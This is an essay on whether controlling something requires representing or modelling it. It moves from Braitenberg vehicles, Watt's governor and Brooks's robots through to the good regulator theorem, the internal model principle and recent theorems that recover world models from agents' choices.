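Suppose a Braitenberg vehicle has two wheels 10 centimetres apart, with a light sensor above each. Each sensor is wired to the motor of the opposite wheel. A sensor 1 metre from a certain lamp produces 1 volt, and the voltage falls with the square of the distance, as the light does. Each volt adds 10 centimetres per second to the wheel's forward speed.

The lamp is 1 metre away, 45 degrees to the left of the direction the vehicle is facing. The left sensor is then 0.97 metres from the lamp and the right sensor 1.04 metres, so they produce 1.07 and 0.93 volts. Because the wires cross, the right wheel rolls at 10.7 centimetres per second and the left wheel at 9.3. The vehicle therefore turns left, at a rate of

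(10.7 − 9.3) / 10 = 0.14 radians per second,

or about 8 degrees per second. If we continue the calculation, the vehicle follows very nearly an arc of a circle, with a radius of about 71 centimetres, that ends at the lamp. With uncrossed wires, the same voltages would turn it away.

Each voltage depends on the light at one sensor and sets the speed of one wheel. Neither voltage alone is enough to locate the lamp, since a brighter lamp farther away could also produce 1.07 volts in the left sensor. The lamp's direction affects the difference between the voltages, but nothing in the circuit subtracts one from the other. The rigid frame does the equivalent by turning when one wheel rolls faster than the other.

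A lamp twice as bright doubles both voltages and both wheel speeds, so the vehicle follows the same arc in half the time. It steers the same way when the brightness changes, although no inner state stays constant. Someone who saw only the path and didn't look inside the vehicle might credit it with something like perceptual constancy, which Burge associates with perception.

*Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) mentions these vehicles as systems that may connect sensors directly to motors and still behave in surprisingly complex ways. Someone with a liberal view of representation can say that each voltage represents the brightness at its sensor. It is much harder to find anything in the vehicle that represents the lamp's position, even though the vehicle steers there.

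### The governor's arms

Watt's governor has to keep an engine's speed steady while the load on the engine changes. The engine turns an upright spindle, and two arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from hinges on the spindle. Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, *l* the length of the arm, and Ω the spindle's speed in radians per second. If we ignore the weight of the arm itself, its angle changes according to the equation

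d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and r measures friction. The first term is the tendency of the spinning ball to swing outwards. The second is gravity pulling it down, and the third slows any movement of the arm.

At a steady speed, the arm settles where the first two terms cancel out:

cos θ = g / (lΩ²).

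An arm half a metre long rests at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 6. Below about 4.4 radians per second, no raised angle satisfies the equation, so the arm hangs straight down.

While the spindle's speed is changing, the arm's angle lags behind it. Suppose the speed jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second. The arm starts at 38 degrees and has to rise 19 degrees, but even without friction it would rise less than 2 degrees in the next tenth of a second. If the speed had instead dropped from 7 to 6, the arm would have started at 66 degrees. So at 6 radians per second, the arm may be at 38 degrees, at 66 or somewhere in between, depending on what the engine was doing a moment earlier.

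The arms also work the steam valve, so their angle affects how the speed is changing at the same time as the speed affects how the angle is changing.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this loop famous in cognitive science in 1995 by comparing it with a computer that could do the same job. The computer would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Each step would pass the next a symbol that stood for the speed or the correction. Watt's governor has no such steps or symbols. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed, because each continuously affects how the other changes, and representation is too simple a relation to describe this coupling. The lag supports his argument, since the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily.

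Van Gelder used the governor to suggest how cognition might work, without claiming that the governor itself thinks. His later article *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) defends the hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which it treats as an open empirical question. A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as the equation for the governor's arms.

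William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed. Watt put the arms between them because the arms' angle varies with the speed and can move a linkage. The angle therefore stands in for the speed, and the valve is its consumer. One admirer of van Gelder conceded in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel may have won on one point.

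The lag is not a good objection to Bechtel. If you move a thermometer from a fridge to a warm kitchen, its reading is wrong for a few minutes, but we do not conclude that thermometers never represent temperature. Coupling is not a decisive objection either. When a ship's officer steers by a position marked on a chart, the steering affects the next position the officer marks, yet each mark represents where the ship is.

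Isaac's *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* argues that opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about simple systems such as the governor. It suggests comparing cognition instead with the MONIAC, an analogue computer that used flowing water to model a national economy. The MONIAC's flows affected one another continuously, as the governor's arms and the engine do, but they also represented flows of money.

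Anthony Chemero takes a position between van Gelder's and Bechtel's. He accepts that we can describe the angle as a representation, but holds that doing so adds nothing to the equations' explanation. Suppose the belt that drives the spindle begins to slip, so that the spindle turns too slowly for the engine's speed. The arms drop, the valve opens and the engine races. Bechtel can say that the angle now misrepresents the speed, which is a useful way to tell a mechanic where the fault is. But the equations also predict that the engine will race, and how quickly, once we change the number that relates the engine's speed to the spindle's. Chemero therefore seems to be right that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to our predictions.

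The mathematics does not settle which description is correct. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) rewrites the governor's equations in terms of active inference, a theory in which organisms act to reduce the mismatch between what they sense and what an inner model predicts. In this version the governor has a model of the steam engine, although the machine itself is unchanged. Baltieri holds that the observer supplies the model, but still values the framework as a mathematical tool. A model in the equations is therefore weak evidence of a model in the machine, which matters for any theorem about whether regulators need models.

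### Brooks's robots

Early mobile robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s and the later CART, built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then carried out the plan. They were very slow, even in rooms specially prepared for them. The CART once failed because the shadows in the room moved with the sun, which confused its estimate of its position. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed doing without a complete model, because "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always up to date, so a robot can rely on it if it senses the right parts often enough.

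Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. In the lowest layer, each sonar echo acted as a push away from the object that reflected it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If a person stood 1 metre to Allen's left and a wall was 2 metres ahead, the pushes would have strengths of 1 and ¼, and Allen would move to the right and slightly backwards. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in front of it.

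The second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so Allen wandered without hitting things. The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. It received no signal when the lower layers swerved round an obstacle, so it used the robot's measured movement to work out how far off course Allen had gone, and corrected the heading.

Herbert, the can-collecting robot, relied on the world even more. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks explains that its control system kept no information for longer than three seconds and that its routines sent each other no messages. One routine used a laser to find objects shaped like soda cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's routines monitored the wheels and moved the arm once the wheels stopped. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers,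 so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would pull back as if the robot had found the can itself.

Herbert also had a simple way to return to its starting point. It navigated by rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied. It followed the outward rules when its hand was empty and the homeward rules when it held a can. The can took the place of a memory that the robot had finished searching. Brooks reports over 100 successful pickups, many hours of reliable navigation and one final run in which Herbert completed the whole task.

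By Millikan's standard, Herbert's stopped wheels could still be a signal, even though the message passes through the world instead of through the control system. The laser routine produces the stop, the arm's routines respond to it, and Herbert's programmer designed them to work together. The arm's search succeeds only if there is a can in front of the robot, so the stop could mean "there is a can here". That signal would be false if someone held the robot still in front of an empty desk.

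### What Brooks denied

Brooks called his best-known paper *Intelligence without Representation*, and critics took him to mean that his robots represented nothing. Parts of the paper encourage this reading. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage describing robots with no variables to fill in, no rules to select and no choices to make, because the state of the world largely determines what they do. Müller quotes another passage, in which Brooks says that at best one process passes a number to another.

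In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks calls the criticism invalid. He says he had rejected traditional AI's methods of representation and any explicit representation of goals inside the machine. He still allows that robots could have "representations which are partial models of the world". He restates the earlier paper's thesis as the claim that a system can behave intelligently without "explicit manipulable internal representations". Shakey's model was manipulable in this sense because a separate planner could work on it to produce a route.

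This thesis allows a robot to store landmarks, as Toto did. Maja Matarić built Toto from the same sort of simple units as Brooks's other robots. It wandered round offices with 12 sonars and a compass. When its sensors gave strong enough evidence of a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused group of units became the node for that landmark and linked to the nodes for neighbouring ones.

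A person could send Toto to a landmark by pressing a button that activated that landmark's node. The activation spread along the links, adding up the length of the route, until it reached the node for Toto's current position. If the total was 20 metres through a corridor's node and 30 metres through a lobby's node, Toto would set off along the corridor, the shorter route. When Toto reached the next landmark, the activation at that landmark's node would give the next direction.

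Herbert's rules could only take it back to its starting point, whereas Toto could go to any landmark it had stored, including ones beyond the range of its sonars. The links between stored landmarks matched which landmarks were next to each other, and Toto used them to find its way. This is close to what Gładziejewski requires of a structural representation. Matarić later made the network predict which landmark should come next so that Toto could recover after getting lost, which partly meets Gładziejewski's condition about detecting error. Yet no central program consulted the map, because the network that stored the landmarks also found the routes.

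Müller concludes that Brooks's real target is central control, and that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI. A number in a computer's memory looks like a representation, while the setting of a logic gate in one of Brooks's robots does not, because programmers can read the number as, say, a position in a room. Müller argues that the two differ only in what they represent for us. He compares the bimetal in a thermostat with a rock that hangs from a tree at an Australian club, where a sign explains that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. People use both to get information, but that does not make either a representation for the thermostat or the rock.

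This is a useful warning against trusting familiar-looking symbols, but Müller's conclusion doesn't account for how the machines use their states. Shakey searched a model for a route, and Toto's network did something similar in a decentralised way, but Herbert had nothing to search. These differences would exist even if nobody looked inside the machines. Müller leaves open whether a state can have the function of representing apart from anyone's purposes. If it can, the three robots may well differ in what they represent.

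### When the situation is not enough

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) asks how far Brooks's approach can go. He points out that Brooks's robots are full of wires carrying messages that covary with edges and other features of the world. If covariation is enough for representation, then Brooks accepts representation too. Kirsh therefore concentrates on Brooks's broader claim that most intelligent activity does not need concepts. On Kirsh's account, someone who has a concept can recognise what different things have in common and can combine the concept with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red, for example, can think of red apples and of red paint.

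Kirsh uses a jigsaw puzzle as an example of a task that suits Brooks's approach. The player must look for the right features of the pieces but doesn't have to plan ahead, because placing one piece correctly never prevents placing another. A robot could similarly find doors by looking for a top right corner and a bottom left corner in a certain arrangement. This would work as long as the robot stayed upright and nobody installed a different kind of door. Kirsh argues that for the approach to work, the present scene must contain a cue to the right action, and the action must not have irreversibly bad consequences later.

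Making tea for guests does not meet these conditions. The tea-maker can pour and stir guided only by the scene in front of them, but the number of cups depends on how many guests are waiting, and the plates have to stay on the tray all the way to the parlour. Kirsh expects similar difficulties when a task involves predicting other agents, preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, or following advice from someone with a different point of view. He also includes problem-solving, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator, and creative activities such as conversation, in which no stimulus dictates what to do next.

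Goals are also hard to handle without representation. A simple robot's hunger and thirst might build up like charge in a capacitor, and when it opened the refrigerator it would choose whatever met the stronger need. Kirsh would rather skip a nasty breakfast in return for a voucher for a five-course lunch, but this robot would eat the breakfast. To choose the voucher, it would have to compare the breakfast in front of it with a lunch it could have only later.

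Kirsh finished his paper in January 1988, before Brooks reported on Toto. Toto could travel to landmarks that it could not sense, so it partly overcame one of the difficulties Kirsh raised, without anything like a concept. But its map would not have helped it take advice or rearrange a refrigerator. Some of Kirsh's tasks seem to require only a stored stand-in for something absent. Others require ideas that the system can combine in new ways, and only these tasks support his argument that robots need concepts.

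### Beer's evolved agents

Engineers designed all the systems described so far, and some deliberately left out maps and plans. Randall Beer instead used simulated evolution to design the controller. In his 2003 study, a simulated agent with a fan of distance sensors and a small neural network moved left and right as circles and diamonds fell towards it one at a time. It had to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Over many rounds, a program selected the networks that did best and varied them. The weights stayed fixed during each trial, but activity in the network carried over from one moment to the next, so the agent followed a stateful rule.

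The agent scanned each object by moving back and forth beneath it, then gradually either settled under it or moved away. Beer explained this with equations that covered the network, the agent's body and the falling object together. The outcome depended on how the agent's movements changed its sensor readings and how those readings changed its movements, throughout the fall. Beer's analysis did not reveal one set of neurons that identified the shape and another that acted on the result. In 2013 Paul Williams and Beer reported that feedback from the environment could lead a single neural circuit to produce several different behaviours.

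These results are evidence against the assumption that an agent needs an inner symbol for each shape to tell circles from diamonds. They are weaker evidence against representation in general. In 2015, Beer and Williams studied an agent that had to respond to an object according to whether it was larger or smaller than an earlier one. They used equations to describe how the agent's activity changed over time, and information theory to trace how information about the sizes moved through the system. An agent can do this task only if some trace of the first object's size remains when the second arrives. Even if its network contains no symbols, that trace could stand in for the first object after it is gone.

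### Where such control should fail

In a sense that even a demanding theorist could accept, control without representation would rely on states that respond to what the system is in contact with now and soon affect it in turn. The system would pick up only the cues its task needs, use the world or its own body as a memory, and have no inner state that stands in for something out of reach. A theorist with a looser definition of representation may still call some of the system's states representations, since the voltages in the vehicle and the angle of the governor's arms vary with outside conditions and guide what happens next.

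A system of this kind should fail when it can no longer sense what it is responding to. If someone switches off the lamp, the Braitenberg vehicle stops because both voltages drop to zero. A desert ant, by contrast, can run towards a nest it does not sense. The system should also have trouble with detours. If there is a sheet of glass in front of the lamp, the vehicle will keep pushing against the glass, because going round it would mean turning away from the light.

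Changing the task should also be difficult. Someone has to rewire the vehicle to make it avoid the lamp, whereas a person could give Toto a new destination by pressing a button. Müller cites a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which describes similar problems with robots that use Brooks's architecture. They are hard to switch to a different task, and they fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways. According to the textbook, commercial robots usually had a reactive layer only at the bottom, with other kinds of control above it.

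Other failures should occur when the same scene calls for different actions. Suppose a robot has to turn left at one door and right at the next, and the two doors look the same. A memoryless robot cannot do this unless it senses some other difference between the two situations. Herbert could respond differently to similar scenes because its hand was empty on the way out and full on the way back.

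Success on such a task therefore does not prove that the system has an inner stand-in. Kirsh notes that animals can easily tell by scent whether they have already visited a spot, so they do not have to remember it. To find out where the memory is, an experimenter has to interfere with the outside cues, as the biologists did when they moved the ants to another channel. With Herbert, the experimenter could put a can in its hand while the robot is on its way out. If the robot's only record of having found a can is the position of its fingers, it should switch to its homeward rules immediately.

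## Does controlling something well require a model of it?

Watt's governor keeps an engine's speed nearly steady, and nothing in it looks like a model of an engine. Yet several mathematical results seem to show that good control requires a model of the system being controlled. If they do, a thermostat that works well enough must contain a model of its room, and only poor controllers can do without representation. The results differ in how they define good control, and even more in how they define a model.

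### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that making a model is a necessary part of regulation. In their setup, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. They define a successful regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

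Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. Heating makes a room comfortable on a cold day and stuffy on a mild one. Without heating, the room is chilly on a cold day and comfortable on a mild one. A regulator that heats only on cold days makes the room comfortable every day, so the outcome has an entropy of 0. A regulator that always heats makes the room comfortable on half the days and stuffy on the rest, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.

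The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes gets different outcomes from the same state. Say it heats on cold days but tosses a coin to decide whether to heat on mild ones. The room is then comfortable on 75% of days and stuffy on 25%, an entropy of 0.81 bits. Moving probability towards the more common outcome always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes outcomes this way can't be optimal. An optimal regulator may still vary its actions in a given state if they all lead to the same outcome, but doing so doesn't lower the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state, so there is a mapping *h* from the system's states to the regulator's actions.

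Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this mapping. In the example, *h* sends "cold" to "heat" and "mild" to "off". They admit that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is unnecessarily complex. Even so, they conclude from their theorem that designers of regulators must make models, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

The theorem is too weak to support these conclusions. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He gives the example of a regulator that only copies the system's state as its output, which counts as a model however complex the system is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem's mapping from states to actions can assign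 the same action to every state.

A bedroom window that stays shut shows how that can happen. The room is quiet every night, whether the street is busy or empty. Because the outcome never varies, the window is an optimal regulator of the noise in the room, and its mapping sends both "busy" and "empty" to "shut". This makes it a model of the street by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though someone who recorded its position every night for a year would learn nothing about the traffic.

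Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. If a more powerful heater made the room stuffy in any weather, leaving it on all year would give an entropy of 0, the same as keeping the room comfortable. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond directly to the system's state, whereas a thermostat can respond only to its strip.

Wentworth first removes the assumption that the regulator can observe the system's state directly. If a regulator's input is enough to work out the system's state, the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out the state, ignored everything else in the input and then chose its action. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, drops the assumption that the state and the action fully determine the outcome. Neither change shows that the regulator works out the state, because a different mechanism could produce the same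 actions.

### When a regulator has to keep a model

Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does have to store something that deserves to be called a model. Suppose a caretaker hears a weather forecast in the evening and can keep only a short note of it. In the morning she learns what she has to decide, and she must make the best decision she can using the note.

If her only decision is whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile when frost is more likely than not, a "yes" or "no" on the note is enough. But if she may have to decide about any precaution at any price, the note has to record the chance of frost itself. A precaution that costs £65 and prevents £100 of frost damage is worth taking if the chance of frost is 70%, but not if it is 60%. For any two different chances of frost, there is some price at which she should take the precaution in one case but not the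 other. If space on the note is scarce, it should leave out everything else, such as who read out the forecast.

The note then contains exactly the probabilities that the forecast justifies. Wentworth proves that any regulator must store the equivalent of these probabilities if it meets four conditions: it makes optimal decisions, it must remember earlier information until later information arrives, it stores as little as it can, and the later information can present it with enough different problems. This is a much better reason to call the stored state a model, because the state stands in for something the regulator can no longer consult, and the regulator uses that state in many ways.

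Most of the reflexes discussed so far fail at least one of the conditions. A bimetal strip stores nothing. The thermostat with a stored bit uses that bit for only one task, like the caretaker who writes "yes" or "no". The theorem gives no reason to think these devices need models, though it doesn't show that they lack them.

### A heater that finds out how much heat it needs

Control engineers have a different result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham set out in a paper of 1976. A heater with a very simple rule shows how it works. Suppose that the temperature *T* of a room changes according to the equation

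dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + u,

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, *u* is the heating in degrees per hour, and time is in hours. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. The heater's set point, the temperature that it should maintain, is 20°.

One obvious rule is to heat in proportion to the error, the gap between the set point and the actual temperature:

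u = 0.4(20 − T).

When it is 0° outside, the room settles at 16°, where heating of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 degrees per hour balances a loss of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. When it is 10° outside, the room settles at 18°. This heater can't hold the room at 20° in either case, because it stops heating at 20°.

Engineers correct this by adding an integral term, a stored value *z* that adds up past errors:

u = 0.4(20 − T) + z, where dz/dt = 0.06(20 − T).

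The stored value, *z*, rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so it can settle only when the room is at exactly 20°. The error is then zero, so *z* alone has to balance the heat loss. It therefore settles at 0.1(20 − T_out), which is 2 when it is 0° outside and 1 when it is 10° outside.

Suppose the outdoor temperature drops suddenly from 10° to 0°. The room cools to about 18.5° over four hours, while *z* rises from 1 to 1.26. A day after the drop, *z* has reached 1.98 and the room is back at 19.9°. The heater's stored value has followed the outdoor temperature, although the heater has no sensor outside.

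This also shows why a stored value is necessary. When the room is at 20°, the error is 0 whatever the weather, yet the heater has to supply 2 degrees per hour on one day and 1 on another. If the error is its only input, something inside the heater must differ between the two days. Wonham (2018) asserts more generally that perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model, and that regulation that stays perfect despite small changes in the system requires both error feedback and an internal model.

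A heater with an outdoor thermometer and no indoor one shows why the second assertion includes changes in the system. Its rule is u = 0.1(20 − T_out), which keeps the room at exactly 20° with no feedback and no stored value. But if the insulation deteriorates and the rate of heat loss rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the room falls to 16.7° when it is 0° outside. The heater with the integral term brings the room back to 20° because *z* rises to 2.4.

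Conant and Ashby ranked these two kinds of control the other way round. They called error-controlled regulation primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but the nervous system normally responds sooner, when the skin senses cold air. Responding early is an advantage, as the 1.5° dip in the room's temperature shows. But a controller that responds only to the causes of disturbances depends on exact information about their effects, and it can't detect when that information is wrong.

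### Does the stored value represent the weather?

In the internal model principle, the model is the rule by which *z* changes, not the value 2 or the value 1. When the error is zero, *z* stays constant, and in the example the outdoor temperature stays constant too, so the controller contains a copy of the disturbance's behavior. If the disturbance behaves differently, the controller needs a different copy. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings 5° either side of its average every 24 hours. The heater with the integral term then lets the room swing about 1° either side of 20°. To eliminate the swing, the controller needs stored values that can oscillate with a 24-hour period on their own, somewhat like a plant's clock.

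The copy can be very crude. For a constant disturbance, it is a quantity that changes only when there is an error. This model includes nothing about walls, windows or the physics of heat. It is more than the shut window has, since *z* takes different values in different conditions, but much less than people usually mean by a model of a house.

Whether the value of *z* represents the outdoor temperature is a further question. The table shows where each heater settles when other conditions also vary.

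| Conditions | Room temperature without the stored value | Room temperature with the stored value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° outside | 16° | 20° | 2 |
| 10° outside | 18° | 20° | 1 |
| 10° outside, with a draught that doubles the rate of heat loss | 16.7° | 20° | 2 |
| 0° outside, with guests who warm the room by 1 degree per hour | 18° | 20° | 1 |

The stored value is the same for a freezing day as for a mild day with a draught. It tracks the outdoor temperature only if the insulation and the other sources of heat stay the same. In every row, it tracks how much heating the room needs to stay at 20°. Millikan's theory would also favour this content, at least if a designed device can have functions. The heater is the consumer of *z*, and it can do its job only if the room needs the amount of heating that *z* specifies. The value would then both describe the room's need and direct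 the heater to meet it. It would be false for some hours after a sudden change in the weather, when the room needs 2 degrees per hour and *z* is still at 1.26.

The stored value has a better claim to be a representation than the bend of a strip does. If the indoor sensor sticks at 20° when *z* has settled at 2, the heater will go on supplying 2 degrees per hour, which is the right amount until the weather changes. The value can therefore keep the heat supply right for a while without any contact with the room. Ramsey could reply that *z* is just an accumulation of past errors, like the charge in Facchin's smoke alarm. But here too, the reason for accumulating it is something the device can't sense, in this case the heat loss.

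### Beliefs for a thermostat and a doorstop

The internal model principle applies to regulators that reduce the error to zero. Many regulators, including most thermostats and living things, only keep something within limits. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that also covers these regulators, but only for systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

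The argument starts with an agent and an environment that affect each other. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the action changes the environment and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a good set, which is all the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set inside the good set, meaning a nonempty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

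A simple example is a thermostat that stores one bit, on or off. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The strip turns the heater on at 19° or below, turns it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set contains every combination in which the room is between 19° and 21°. If the room starts at 19° with the heater on, it warms to 20° and then 21°, where the heater turns off, and then cools through 20° back to 19°. The regulating set therefore has four members: on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 21° and off at 20°. It excludes "on at 21°", which is in the good set but leads to 22°.

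The belief map assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that go with it in the regulating set. In symbols, for an agent state *x* and a regulating set *R*,

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

For the thermostat, ψ(on) is "19° or 20°" and ψ(off) is "20° or 21°". An observer can treat these as the thermostat's beliefs about the room.

For this to make sense, the beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19° or 20° and that the heater is on can work out that the room will next be at 20° or 21°. If the strip then turns the heater off, the room must be at 21°, which fits the thermostat's new belief that it is at 20° or 21°. If the strip does nothing, the room must be at 20°, which fits the unchanged belief that it is at 19° or 20°. In both cases the thermostat's belief is less precise than it could be, which Virgo and colleagues allow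 because someone may forget details they don't need.

The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the environment is in a state that the agent's belief allows. The agent's state and the environment's state then form a combination in the regulating set. The system never leaves this set, so the next two states also form a combination in it, which means that the agent's new belief allows the environment's new state. The beliefs therefore always change consistently. Conversely, any consistent beliefs of this kind correspond to a set of combinations that the system never leaves. Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, everything the agent believes possible is satisfactory. Virgo and colleagues conclude that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

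A good regulator's model need not be *useful*. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which succeeds at its task just by existing. It has only one state, so its belief map has only one entry, the whole regulating set, and its belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme. The detective's beliefs depend on a long series of interactions with witnesses and evidence, so we would expect the belief map to reflect what the detective knows. Virgo and colleagues place systems like Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents between these extremes. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer has to start by building a model.

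The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective. Its belief rules out one of three temperatures, and a single bit determines which one. The belief also depends on what the observer counts as satisfactory. If anything between 10° and 30° is acceptable, the largest regulating set grows, and the same "on" state becomes the belief that the room is somewhere between 10° and 29°, even though the thermostat hasn't changed. If the thermostat would regulate a fish tank equally well, then under the theorem, an observer can also interpret it as having beliefs about the water instead of the room.

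As long as the system stays in the regulating set, the beliefs that the belief map assigns to it are true by definition. They can be false only if something outside the model intervenes. For example, someone might open a window while the heater is off, so that the room falls to 18° while the thermostat "believes" it is at 20° or 21°. The belief map therefore provides a standard of correctness, but that standard comes from the observer's choices, not from any function the thermostat has. The theorem shows that a good regulator can always be described as having a model, but not that this description explains anything, which Ramsey requires of a representation.

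### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by requiring much more of the agent, which can be given many different goals, such as visiting one place and then another. Its policy is a fixed rule that determines its action from the history so far and the current goal. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A shut window is not a world model in this sense because it does not predict what will happen.

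Their environments have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to a certain depth.

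The first theorem shows that an observer can work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. An experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals for ten pushes, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first action must show which goal it has chosen.

If *r* is 6, "at most 6" has a 35% chance and "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a good agent chooses "more". If *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so a good agent switches to "at most". The experimenter can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the door opens about 7 times in 10. More pushes make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late, but not by much if its failure rate is low.

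For an agent that can achieve goals up to depth *n*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an outcome has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent does as well as possible on goals up to depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one would have to handle goals up to depth 101 to give the same guarantee. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error at depth 51 could be about 0.02, so even an agent that performs perfectly up to that depth may not have to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

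Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and the established method of inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, using a policy and its goals to find a world model. They start from Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, and present their result as evidence against a shortcut to general intelligence that avoids models.

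### Agents that only need the next step right

Their second theorem matters at least as much for fixed reflexes. It covers agents with only immediate goals, which succeed or fail right after the first action. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its choices don't narrow down the value of any individual transition probability. Such an agent therefore needs no world model in this sense.

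For example, if the goal is for the door to be open at the next step, the robot only needs to push rather than pull. It would push whether pushing worked 60% or 90% of the time, provided that pulling worked less often. We can therefore infer from its choices which action is better, but not how likely either is to succeed. The right choice between "at most 7" and "more than 7", however, depends on how often pushing works.

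A thermostat doesn't need a model by this standard, because it has one goal at a time and the right response depends only on whether the room is too cold now. Toto, the robot that could travel to any landmark it had stored, is a harder case. Reaching a landmark eventually is a single sub-goal, so it has a depth of 1, and the first theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. The second theorem doesn't cover it either, because reaching a landmark isn't an immediate outcome. Toto did use a map, but these theorems don't show that it needed one.

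Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the first theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on recordings of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer recordings learned to achieve deeper goals. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Still, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, although the environment was very small.

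*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that always chose between the two options by coin toss could reach a failure rate of one half without its choices revealing anything. The guarantee is also weaker. For a true probability of 0.5, a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random in an environment it can fully observe. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that does not act at random.

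Oddly, the theorem's extension to hidden environments applies even when all the states look the same to the agent. It implies that a sufficiently good agent's choices still reveal how the states behave, which is possible because the goals refer to the true states, whatever the agent observes. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than act at random for as long as it takes, and it may achieve its goal without ever being able to tell. But to make the first choice well, it must somehow have the right probabilities built in.

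Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind that observation. A time limit might also make the result false. So the extension shows that an agent which succeeds at tasks *about* hidden states must carry information about them, but not that every agent with poor senses must model what it can't see.

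### The giant lookup table

All these results concern what a system does, and different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, since its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

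An agent could work in the same way, using a table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal. If the actions are good enough, the table meets the definition of an agent in the first theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies whatever the agent's internal design. An experimenter could therefore recover an accurate world model from the table by looking up the actions it lists for choices about doors.

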